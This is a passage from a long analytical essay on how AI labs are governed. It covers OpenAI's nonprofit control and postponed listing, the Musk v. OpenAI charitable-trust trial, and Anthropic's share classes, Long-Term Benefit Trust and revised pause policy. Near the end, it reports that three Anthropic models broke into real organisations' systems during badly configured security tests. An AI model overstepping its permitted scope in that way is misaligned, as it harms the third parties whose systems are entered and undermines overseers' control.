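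It is unclear whether the Foundation was responsible for these decisions. Kolter's committee can block a release such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but its authority over training is less clear. The California memorandum lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models, but mentions only releases as something it can halt. Executives could also have made all these decisions themselves and told the committee afterwards.

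We can't tell who made OpenAI stop just from the fact that it did. The most convincing evidence of nonprofit control would be a record of the committee insisting on a halt that executives opposed. If they agreed, the episode would show that OpenAI was being careful, but it wouldn't test the Foundation's power. The attorneys general are well placed to find out which happened, because they can ask at their regular meetings with OpenAI.

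### The postponed stock-market listing

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same months. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed the paperwork with American regulators by late June 2026. It also reports that OpenAI had an audited net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025, on revenue of around $13 billion. A company losing that much has to keep raising money, and public investors are one of the few sources large enough.

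The first explanation for the delay in going public was the price. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) recounts a June New York Times report that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion and had called anything lower a "nonstarter". His advisers worried about volatile technology shares and the fall in SpaceX's stock after it went public.

By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) reported that the markets weren't the reason. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connected the wait with growing fears about safety. Private investors were reportedly paying more than Altman's target price by November, which fits his later explanation better than the earlier one. But OpenAI had cut the amount it hoped to raise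 from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand, so the markets probably still mattered.

A stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for its grants. The Foundation would keep control through its Class N stock unless it gave up the powers attached to that stock. But a listing would bring in many more shareholders who had bought OpenAI's stock for the return, and if the Foundation's directors needed to hold back a dangerous model, they would have to do so while the public share price fell.

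## Whether the founding promise was legally binding: Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general were negotiating with OpenAI over its restructuring, Elon Musk was suing in federal court to stop the restructuring. He claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust that bound OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology. If he was right, the founders had given up the right to change OpenAI's structure, whether or not they realised it.

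### When a gift creates a trust

A charitable trust exists when someone holds property for a purpose that benefits the public. In California, a claimant must prove that the giver intended to create a trust, that the trust had property and that its purpose was charitable. Musk had clearly given money. He had also contributed time, advice and his reputation, but OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion to avoid a trial that these didn't count because nobody can hold them in trust.

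The harder question was what Musk had given the money for. Suppose a donor gives a university hospital $1 million "to support medical research". The hospital holds that money in trust and can't spend it on a car park. If the donor gives the $1 million without naming a purpose, the hospital can build the car park as long as it serves the hospital's general purposes. The hospital has to use both gifts for charity, but only the gift for research creates a trust with specific terms.

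OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general. It argued that the conditions he cited were commitments it had made to everyone in its founding documents, and that its accounts showed no restricted donations. Musk replied that he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor's condition can create a trust even if it matches the charity's existing mission, as when someone gives money to a research hospital for research. Her order, which FindLaw reproduces, left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

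The evidence for the open-source term was weak. OpenAI's original certificate promised to open source its technology only "when applicable", and in April 2020 OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute". Musk had also agreed with Sutskever in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, so it seems unlikely that openness was a fixed condition of his later gifts.

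Musk was more explicit about the nonprofit in a September 2017 email, which told the others either to leave or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and said he would provide no more funding until they committed to stay. He had already stopped his quarterly donations, but he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. A condition set in that email could have applied only to the later rent, because a donor can't add conditions to money the charity already has. Musk had given more than two-thirds of his $38 million before he sent it.

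### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

Even a clear condition is of little use to a donor who can't enforce it. Courts traditionally left enforcement to the attorney general, partly to protect charities from lawsuits by anyone who disliked how they were run. In 1964 California's Supreme Court ruled that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, could also sue, because attorneys general couldn't police every charity.

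It is less clear whether donors can sue. American judges often rely on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by legal scholars. Its 1959 edition barred the person who created a charitable trust from suing to enforce it, but the 2012 edition allows such suits. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change and that a donor could sue only with a right to get the property back, which Musk had disclaimed.

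The judge sided with Musk. She relied partly on a 2005 case about a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The money was to go to another medical school if the university didn't meet the donor's conditions. The university failed to hire anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue even though the money would never have returned to it.

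OpenAI also objected that Musk hadn't given it the money directly. Most of his cash had come through donor-advised funds and YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for tax exemption. Someone who pays into a donor-advised fund gives up ownership of the money but can advise the fund where to send it. OpenAI said that Musk therefore had no legal interest in the money by the time OpenAI received it.

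That argument had some support, since a federal appeals court had rejected a donor's lawsuit against such a fund in 2022. But that donor had sued over the fund's fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity his money was meant for. The judge noted that the funds had followed Musk's advice, and thought the rule OpenAI argued for would leave too many charitable gifts unprotected.

Musk had also applied to sue on behalf of California's attorney general, who refused. If the judge had agreed with OpenAI that donors could not sue, only public officials could have enforced whatever the founders promised in 2015.

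### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. The judge dismissed many of them, including those for racketeering and breach of an express contract.

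The lack of a written contract was a weakness in Musk's case. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without one. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360. But she offered an early trial because the public would suffer if OpenAI converted unlawfully. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest thought she had left open the possibility that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, as quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

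That October Musk dropped his claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract. He still claimed unjust enrichment, for which a court can make a defendant give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. His fraud claims survived the January 2026 ruling, but the jury considered only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge had postponed his competition claims, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him, to a later phase.

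Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, so he had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach and substantially helped. His evidence included notes from an October 2020 meeting where Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning [presumably OpenAI]". Microsoft answered that in each investment agreement, OpenAI had assured it the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. The judge thought a jury could reasonably decide either way.

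Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to charity and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman removed from the board. The $150 billion was almost 4,000 times what he had donated, but courts can make people who profit from breaking a trust give up their gains as well as the original property. Musk wouldn't have received the money himself, though a weaker OpenAI would have helped xAI.

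### The arguments at trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's argument went roughly like this:

1. Altman asked Musk to fund a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and share it widely, and Musk gave money on those terms.
2. The terms created a charitable trust.
3. OpenAI broke the trust by moving its staff and technology into a company that could enrich investors.
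4. Altman and Brockman profited from this, and Microsoft knowingly helped them.
5. Musk couldn't have known how far OpenAI had changed until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced around the start of 2023.
6. Therefore, the defendants owe their gains to the charity.

Musk's best evidence for the first premise was a 2015 text exchange with Altman, who asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely for everyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

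The texts show that Musk cared about OpenAI's structure before he gave money and that Altman knew it. But Altman was describing a plan, which is different from promising never to change it. OpenAI made much of this in its own argument:

1. Nobody promised Musk that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit, and his gifts weren't specific enough to create a trust.
2. Musk knew that OpenAI might need a for-profit company, and tried to control one himself.
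3. OpenAI had spent his donations years before the deadline for suing.
4. The nonprofit survived, with a stake worth about $200 billion.
5. Musk knew about the for-profit company by 2019.
6. Therefore, OpenAI broke no trust, and Musk sued too late in any case.

Musk's attempt to take control in 2017 is only weak evidence of what he intended when he began donating. It couldn't excuse a breach by OpenAI, because a charitable trust exists for the public's benefit, not the donor's. The nonprofit's wealth also doesn't prove that OpenAI kept to the terms of a trust, since breaking those terms can be very profitable.

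OpenAI also argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival. Under this defence, a court can refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter.

The parties also disagreed over a California law on requests for charitable donations. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk argued that Altman's requests created a trust under that law even if Musk's own conditions didn't. OpenAI had earlier argued that the law covers appeals to the public and doesn't apply when a charity asks one of its own members for money.

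### Why the jury never reached the promise

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They didn't get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding immediately and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

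Claimants had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. In California, that period begins when the claimant discovers the wrong or has good reason to investigate. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so his trust claim was too late if the period began before August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was too late if it began before August 2022. The cutoff for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

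OpenAI had strong evidence that Musk knew enough by then. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. When the press covered the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020, eleven months before the earliest deadline, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

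Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him only some of the facts. Altman had written to him in 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", although the first investors could receive up to 100 times their money. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the profit cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred to the company. But the time limit for suing began once Musk knew enough that a reasonable person would have looked into it, even if he didn't know every detail.

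OpenAI's victory on timing is not evidence that it kept its promise, because it could have won even if it had broken it. Suppose a donor gives a town a house to use as a free clinic, and the town openly turns it into offices. If she sues ten years later, a court can dismiss her case as too late without deciding whether the town was allowed to convert the house.

The deadline also made Musk's case harder to argue, because the clearer he made it that OpenAI had abandoned its promise in 2019 or 2020, the easier it was for OpenAI to say that he should have noticed. The jury decided the case on timing. After the verdict, Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

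### What came out in evidence

The case revealed details of OpenAI's structure. In 2019 the nonprofit transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new company. An OpenAI representative testified that the total profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to receive this before the nonprofit got any of the rest. Earlier press reports had put the early investors' limit at about $100 billion.

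The January 2026 order also gives Microsoft's caps, which had been unclear:

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI did lower the multiple for Microsoft's later investments, but the three caps still add up to $92 billion before any increases.

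In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman shared with Microsoft his plans for another restructuring. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". American charities can lose their tax exemption if they serve private interests too much, so OpenAI may have had a legal reason for the change. Even so, its leaders were considering ending nonprofit control well before 2024, when investors made their money conditional on a restructuring.

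Musk's lawyers also presented evidence that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. A founder can profit from a lab's growth by owning shares in its suppliers, so his shares in the lab itself may be a poor measure of what he stands to gain.

The trial revealed much less about whether OpenAI had put safety first. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety because the claims concerned a charitable trust. She also called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning of the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building his own for-profit AI company.

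### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He also accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. In July 2026 xAI gave notice of an appeal against OpenAI in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

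An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk should have known is largely factual. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Murray and Andhov (2026) expect an appeals court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable claimant should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

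The court's unusual use of an advisory jury might complicate Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Musk would therefore have to show that the judge's own conclusion was wrong.

If he succeeded, he would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI broke it, and OpenAI could again dispute his right to sue. Murray and Andhov say the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purpose. The attorneys general weren't parties to the lawsuit, so they can still enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose and the commitments it made to them in 2025.

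## Anthropic: investors, a public benefit purpose and an outside trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general can hold it to its purpose the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware can with OpenAI. Its founders set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), and in 2023 they created an outside trust that would eventually choose most of the directors. When they listed the company in 2026, they gave themselves a majority in most shareholder votes.

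### Leaving OpenAI

The seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic early the next year. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice president of safety and policy. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements over AI safety. Dario Amodei has described it more as a loss of trust. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft wasn't why he left, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive when he could build his own with people he trusted.

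Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic has never made the Charter's boldest promise, to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to building AGI.

The founders gave up good jobs, but researchers with their record could easily have found others, and they would own much of the new company. Their departure is decent evidence that they really disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, but weaker evidence of what they would do once their own company faced the same pressures.

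### Who paid for it

Anthropic's earliest backers included people who already worried about advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded research on existential risk for years, led the first round in May 2021. The round raised $124.6 million, according to Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024).

The next large backer was FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which invested $500 million in April 2022. Amodei later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had kept Bankman-Fried off the board and given him non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, and the people winding it up had to sell its stake of about 8% in Anthropic to repay customers.

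The estate sold its shares in two stages, a few months apart, and received more than $1.3 billion in all. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by the investment platform Augment, puts the proceeds at $884 million, which covers only the first stage. Notice gives a price of $11.23 a share for the 2022 round, so $500 million bought about 44.5 million shares. At the 2024 price of about $30, $884 million would buy 29.5 million shares, or about two-thirds of the stake.

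By then Amazon and Google had become the main investors. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion within a year, mostly from those two. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones.

Much of the money goes back to the investors as payment for computing power. In a 2026 funding announcement posted by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, which owns the competing AI lab xAI.

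Amazon and Alphabet cannot vote on ordinary matters, but a long delay would affect them as both suppliers and shareholders. Augment cites a Fortune report that about half of both companies' recent AI profit gains came from marking up their Anthropic shares.

### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic was at first selective about money from the Gulf states. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company on national security grounds, CNBC reported. But a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala bought the largest block of those shares.

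In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Wired published parts of the memo in *Leaked Memo* (2025). Amodei wrote that the money would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would benefit greatly from access to it if it wanted to stay at the frontier. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September.

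The memo is useful evidence because Amodei wrote it for colleagues and admitted something embarrassing. He gave them the same reason Anthropic gives in public, which is consistent with a sincere aim and means he was willing to change his position. He had argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI, so he was compromising his own principles in return for capital. He wanted to limit the investors to a purely financial role, but he admitted that the hope of future investment could give them some influence anyway.

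### From $4 billion to the stock market

| Date | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4 billion |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion |
| November 2025 | $350 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion |
| November 2026 (listing) | About $1.5 trillion |

The 2023 valuation comes from Notice, the 2025 valuations from Observer, and the May 2026 valuation from a CNBC report cited in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The May 2026 valuation is based on the offer price of about $83 a share.

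Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June 2026, filed it publicly on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A lab with that much cash doesn't have to please investors before its next funding round, which OpenAI had to do in 2024 and 2025.

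But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. Estimates of its commitments for computing power vary because journalists counted different things. Kahawatungu added up the contracts with named suppliers and got $637 billion, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The latest figure, $895.4 billion, comes from an amended filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. At that rate it would take about 13 years to bring in $895.4 billion, so its plans assume that sales will keep growing very fast. A long pause would put that growth at risk even if no investor complained.

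### Five classes of share

Anthropic's founders and an independent trust control different votes, according to the company's S-1 filing of October 2026. The filing therefore supports both the reports on the listing that said seven people would control Anthropic and those that said the trust would.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
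| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Alphabet | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

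Class F is new and, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders had no extra votes before it. The Class F share's voting weight adjusts whenever the number of other votes changes, so issuing new stock can't dilute it. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become voting Class A shares, but the founders still have 50.1% of the votes.

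Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the Class F share votes. Four founders can therefore control the LLC, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone. Some decisions need a larger majority. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no vote in the LLC.

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, the Class F share generally follows the votes cast by Class A shareholders if the founders can't reach a majority. Public investors would therefore have the most influence when the founders are divided.

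The company takes back the founders' share if fewer than three of the seven founders remain eligible for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days then pass, about 18 months in all. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters, but the trust would keep its right to choose most of the directors. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, which would slow any attempt to take over the company through shareholder votes.

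### What the trust can do

Anthropic intends the Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company's leaders picked the original five in 2023, and trustees now choose their successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

The trustees don't run the company or approve its models. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, a point an Anthropic spokesperson stressed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in late 2023, when clients and investors wanted to know whether Anthropic might repeat OpenAI's crisis. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and owe duties to shareholders as well as the public.

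Anthropic introduced this power gradually. The trust could choose one of five directors in 2023, and the number was due to rise to three by the end of 2024. But the trustees were slow to choose directors, and Anthropic didn't announce that their choices made up a majority of the board until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

That majority lasted only until May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, stepped down. This left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital). The trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats, not of the directors currently serving. Until it fills a vacant seventh seat, its directors can only tie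 with the others.

### How shareholders can override the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most changes to the trust to have the trustees' agreement. But "failsafe" provisions let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

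Zach Stein-Perlman criticised this arrangement in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He wrote that Anthropic hadn't published the size of the supermajorities, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. If Amazon and Google could abolish the trust, for example, it would offer little protection against them.

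Those two companies have no vote on ordinary matters under the 2026 share structure, which resolves part of that objection. The structure also makes the founders much more important. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the main threat to its independence comes from inside Anthropic.

### Two disputes, seat by seat

Suppose Anthropic's board has its full seven directors, four of them chosen by the trust. The company has finished a new model that the trustees consider dangerous, but investors want it on sale this quarter.

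The investors can't vote on the release, which is up to the directors and executives. They also can't replace the board. Even if every Class A shareholder voted together, they would have 49.9% of the votes against the founders' 50.1%. With the founders' help they could replace three directors, but not the trust's four. Shareholders with enough stock could sue, but they would probably lose, because a PBC's directors are allowed to put the public's safety ahead of profit.

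The trust should win this dispute 4–3 if its directors agree with it, but each director must use her own judgement. The trustees could replace a director who voted for the release, but by then customers might already be using the model. The trust also has to find out about the problem in time. OpenAI's directors depended on executives for their information in 2023, and Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the work than those directors were.

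Now suppose the trustees want a six-month delay, and the founders and Razavi oppose it. The board again votes 4–3 for the delay. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them at this stage, because the Class F share doesn't vote on the trust's directors. If Dario Amodei refused to carry out the decision, the board could dismiss him.

The founders' best response would be to ask employees to help overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the employees would decide the outcome. At OpenAI, about 97% of staff sided with the chief executive against the board, and Anthropic's staff also own shares that could lose value in a long delay. But many joined because of the safety mission, and they might side with trustees who could show that a model was dangerous. The trustees would do best to explain themselves early, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

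The trust is therefore a much stronger check on outside investors than on the founders. Investors were the obvious danger when Anthropic designed the trust, but the founders may also be one if they come to believe that whatever keeps Anthropic ahead is good for the world.

### Too weak or too strong

Before the listing, several critics expected investors to get their way on anything important. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* thought a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the race to build AGI, and argued that Google and Amazon wouldn't have invested unless they had more power than the staff or the trust. Another replied that people often invest in something that might become worthless if the expected return is high enough. The two companies may also have thought such a pause unlikely. That reply seems right, since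 both companies accepted shares without ordinary votes.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even unusual structures like those at OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to hold back the profit motive. Anthropic's trustees have no shares, but its directors, managers and staff do, and the company's spending commitments give all of them reasons to keep selling its products.

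Mowshowitz complains that the trust lacks expertise in AI safety and looks like a body for good corporate governance instead. Its original members included Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, who left in 2024 for a government post. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, and neither is an AI researcher. At OpenAI, by contrast, a computer scientist chairs the safety committee, which can halt a release. A committee of experienced outsiders may be good at checking whether managers followed their own procedures, but will find it harder to judge whether those procedures are adequate.

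Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, has the opposite worry. Fortune (2026) quotes him on Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over the company's social mission after Unilever bought it. When the brand's stand on a political dispute led seven American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, Unilever couldn't easily remove the people responsible. Fried called this "an ill-considered arrangement". A trust that nobody could overrule, and whose trustees owned no shares and answered to nobody, might do similar damage at Anthropic.

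Anthropic can cite Fried's concern in defence of its override, which reassures investors worried about a reckless trust but makes the trust less reassuring to everyone else. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat, although she thought Anthropic had built its structure for stability.

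Protecting the mission from public shareholders doesn't explain why the founders took the 50.1% of votes themselves, since they could have given those votes to the trust. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They may well know the technology and the mission better than the trustees, but founders who wanted control for its own sake would make the same claim. The founders hold nearly equal stakes and one vote each in Founder LLC, which is evidence that none of them sought to dominate the others, unlike at OpenAI in 2017.

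### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than those safeguards. The essay also cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

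Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it didn't make sense to be bound by unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead.

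The original policy also allowed exceptions, but much narrower ones. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By 2026, it could loosen them if an ordinary competitor had a similar model.

OpenAI's leaders had only said they were "hopeful" about keeping the structure they later changed, whereas Anthropic's employees apparently presented the pause promise as a safeguard that would hold when the company was tempted to break it. Anyone who took a job or invested because of that has a fair complaint, even though Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. The "binding commitment" account therefore fits Anthropic's founders no better than OpenAI's.

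Anthropic also risked little when it made the promise, because it was worth about $4 billion and had no model close to requiring a pause. By November 2025 it was worth almost 90 times as much, so a pause had become far more expensive. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI also became far more expensive to keep.

### Whether a safety-minded lab must compete

Anthropic's defence of the change rests on an argument it has made in various forms since its founding:

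1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Some of the most serious dangers can be studied only in the most capable models.
3. A lab with such models can also influence governments and set standards that rivals copy.
4. Building them takes enormous sums, which come from investors and customers.
5. Therefore, a lab that cares about safety should compete at the frontier, and shouldn't stop on its own.

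This argument closely resembles the one OpenAI's founders made in 2017 for seeking investors, except that OpenAI is now one of the competitors to worry about. Each premise has some support. Experiments on a small model can miss behaviour that appears only in a larger one, and several labs published safety policies after Anthropic did.

The weakest premise is that other companies will build powerful AI anyway. They probably will, but how soon depends partly on Anthropic, because a strong competitor gives them a reason to spend more and test less. Someone could accept that Anthropic does excellent safety research and still think it has shortened the time available for that research to be useful.

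The argument also makes it hard to say when Anthropic should ever stop. If a pause is worthwhile only with a comfortable lead, competitors can keep Anthropic from pausing just by staying close. Yet the race is most dangerous when several labs are close, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic could reply that stopping alone would achieve little in those conditions. That may be true, but then the safeguard would have to be an agreement between labs or a law rather than Anthropic's own restraint.

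Founders who wanted wealth or influence would find this argument very convenient, so making it isn't evidence of sincerity. Their refusal to do things that would help them compete is more informative. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic risked losing government contracts and customers who sell to the government. This is good evidence that it will give up money for some principles, although the dispute also won it admirers and concerned how customers use Claude rather than how fast Anthropic develops it.

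### The summer pause and the call to slow down

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

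After a break-in, Anthropic had the same commercial reasons to be careful as OpenAI, which also paused some training that summer. Anthropic's pause is modest evidence of care, and it was a smaller sacrifice than OpenAI's decision to shelve a model it had planned to sell. The pause also doesn't show whether the trust influenced the decision.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators.

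Anthropic filed its prospectus six weeks later. Mowshowitz found that it repeated the commitment on evaluators but told investors the company wouldn't slow down alone, which Amodei had never promised to do. He also found that the business plan centres on "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. So while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, his company was telling investors that its future depended on the kind of progress most likely to speed up AI development.

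A lab can want every lab to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, just as a country can favour disarmament but keep its weapons until others agree. The test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether it would accept an agreement that hurt its own position, such as one that froze the labs in place while OpenAI was ahead, but nobody has yet offered it one.

Anthropic also warns investors that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the public benefit, NDTV Profit reported, and that it may make decisions that conflict even with its long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times. Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, so it gives up little by including them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic's public statements differ in emphasis between audiences,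 much as OpenAI's did.

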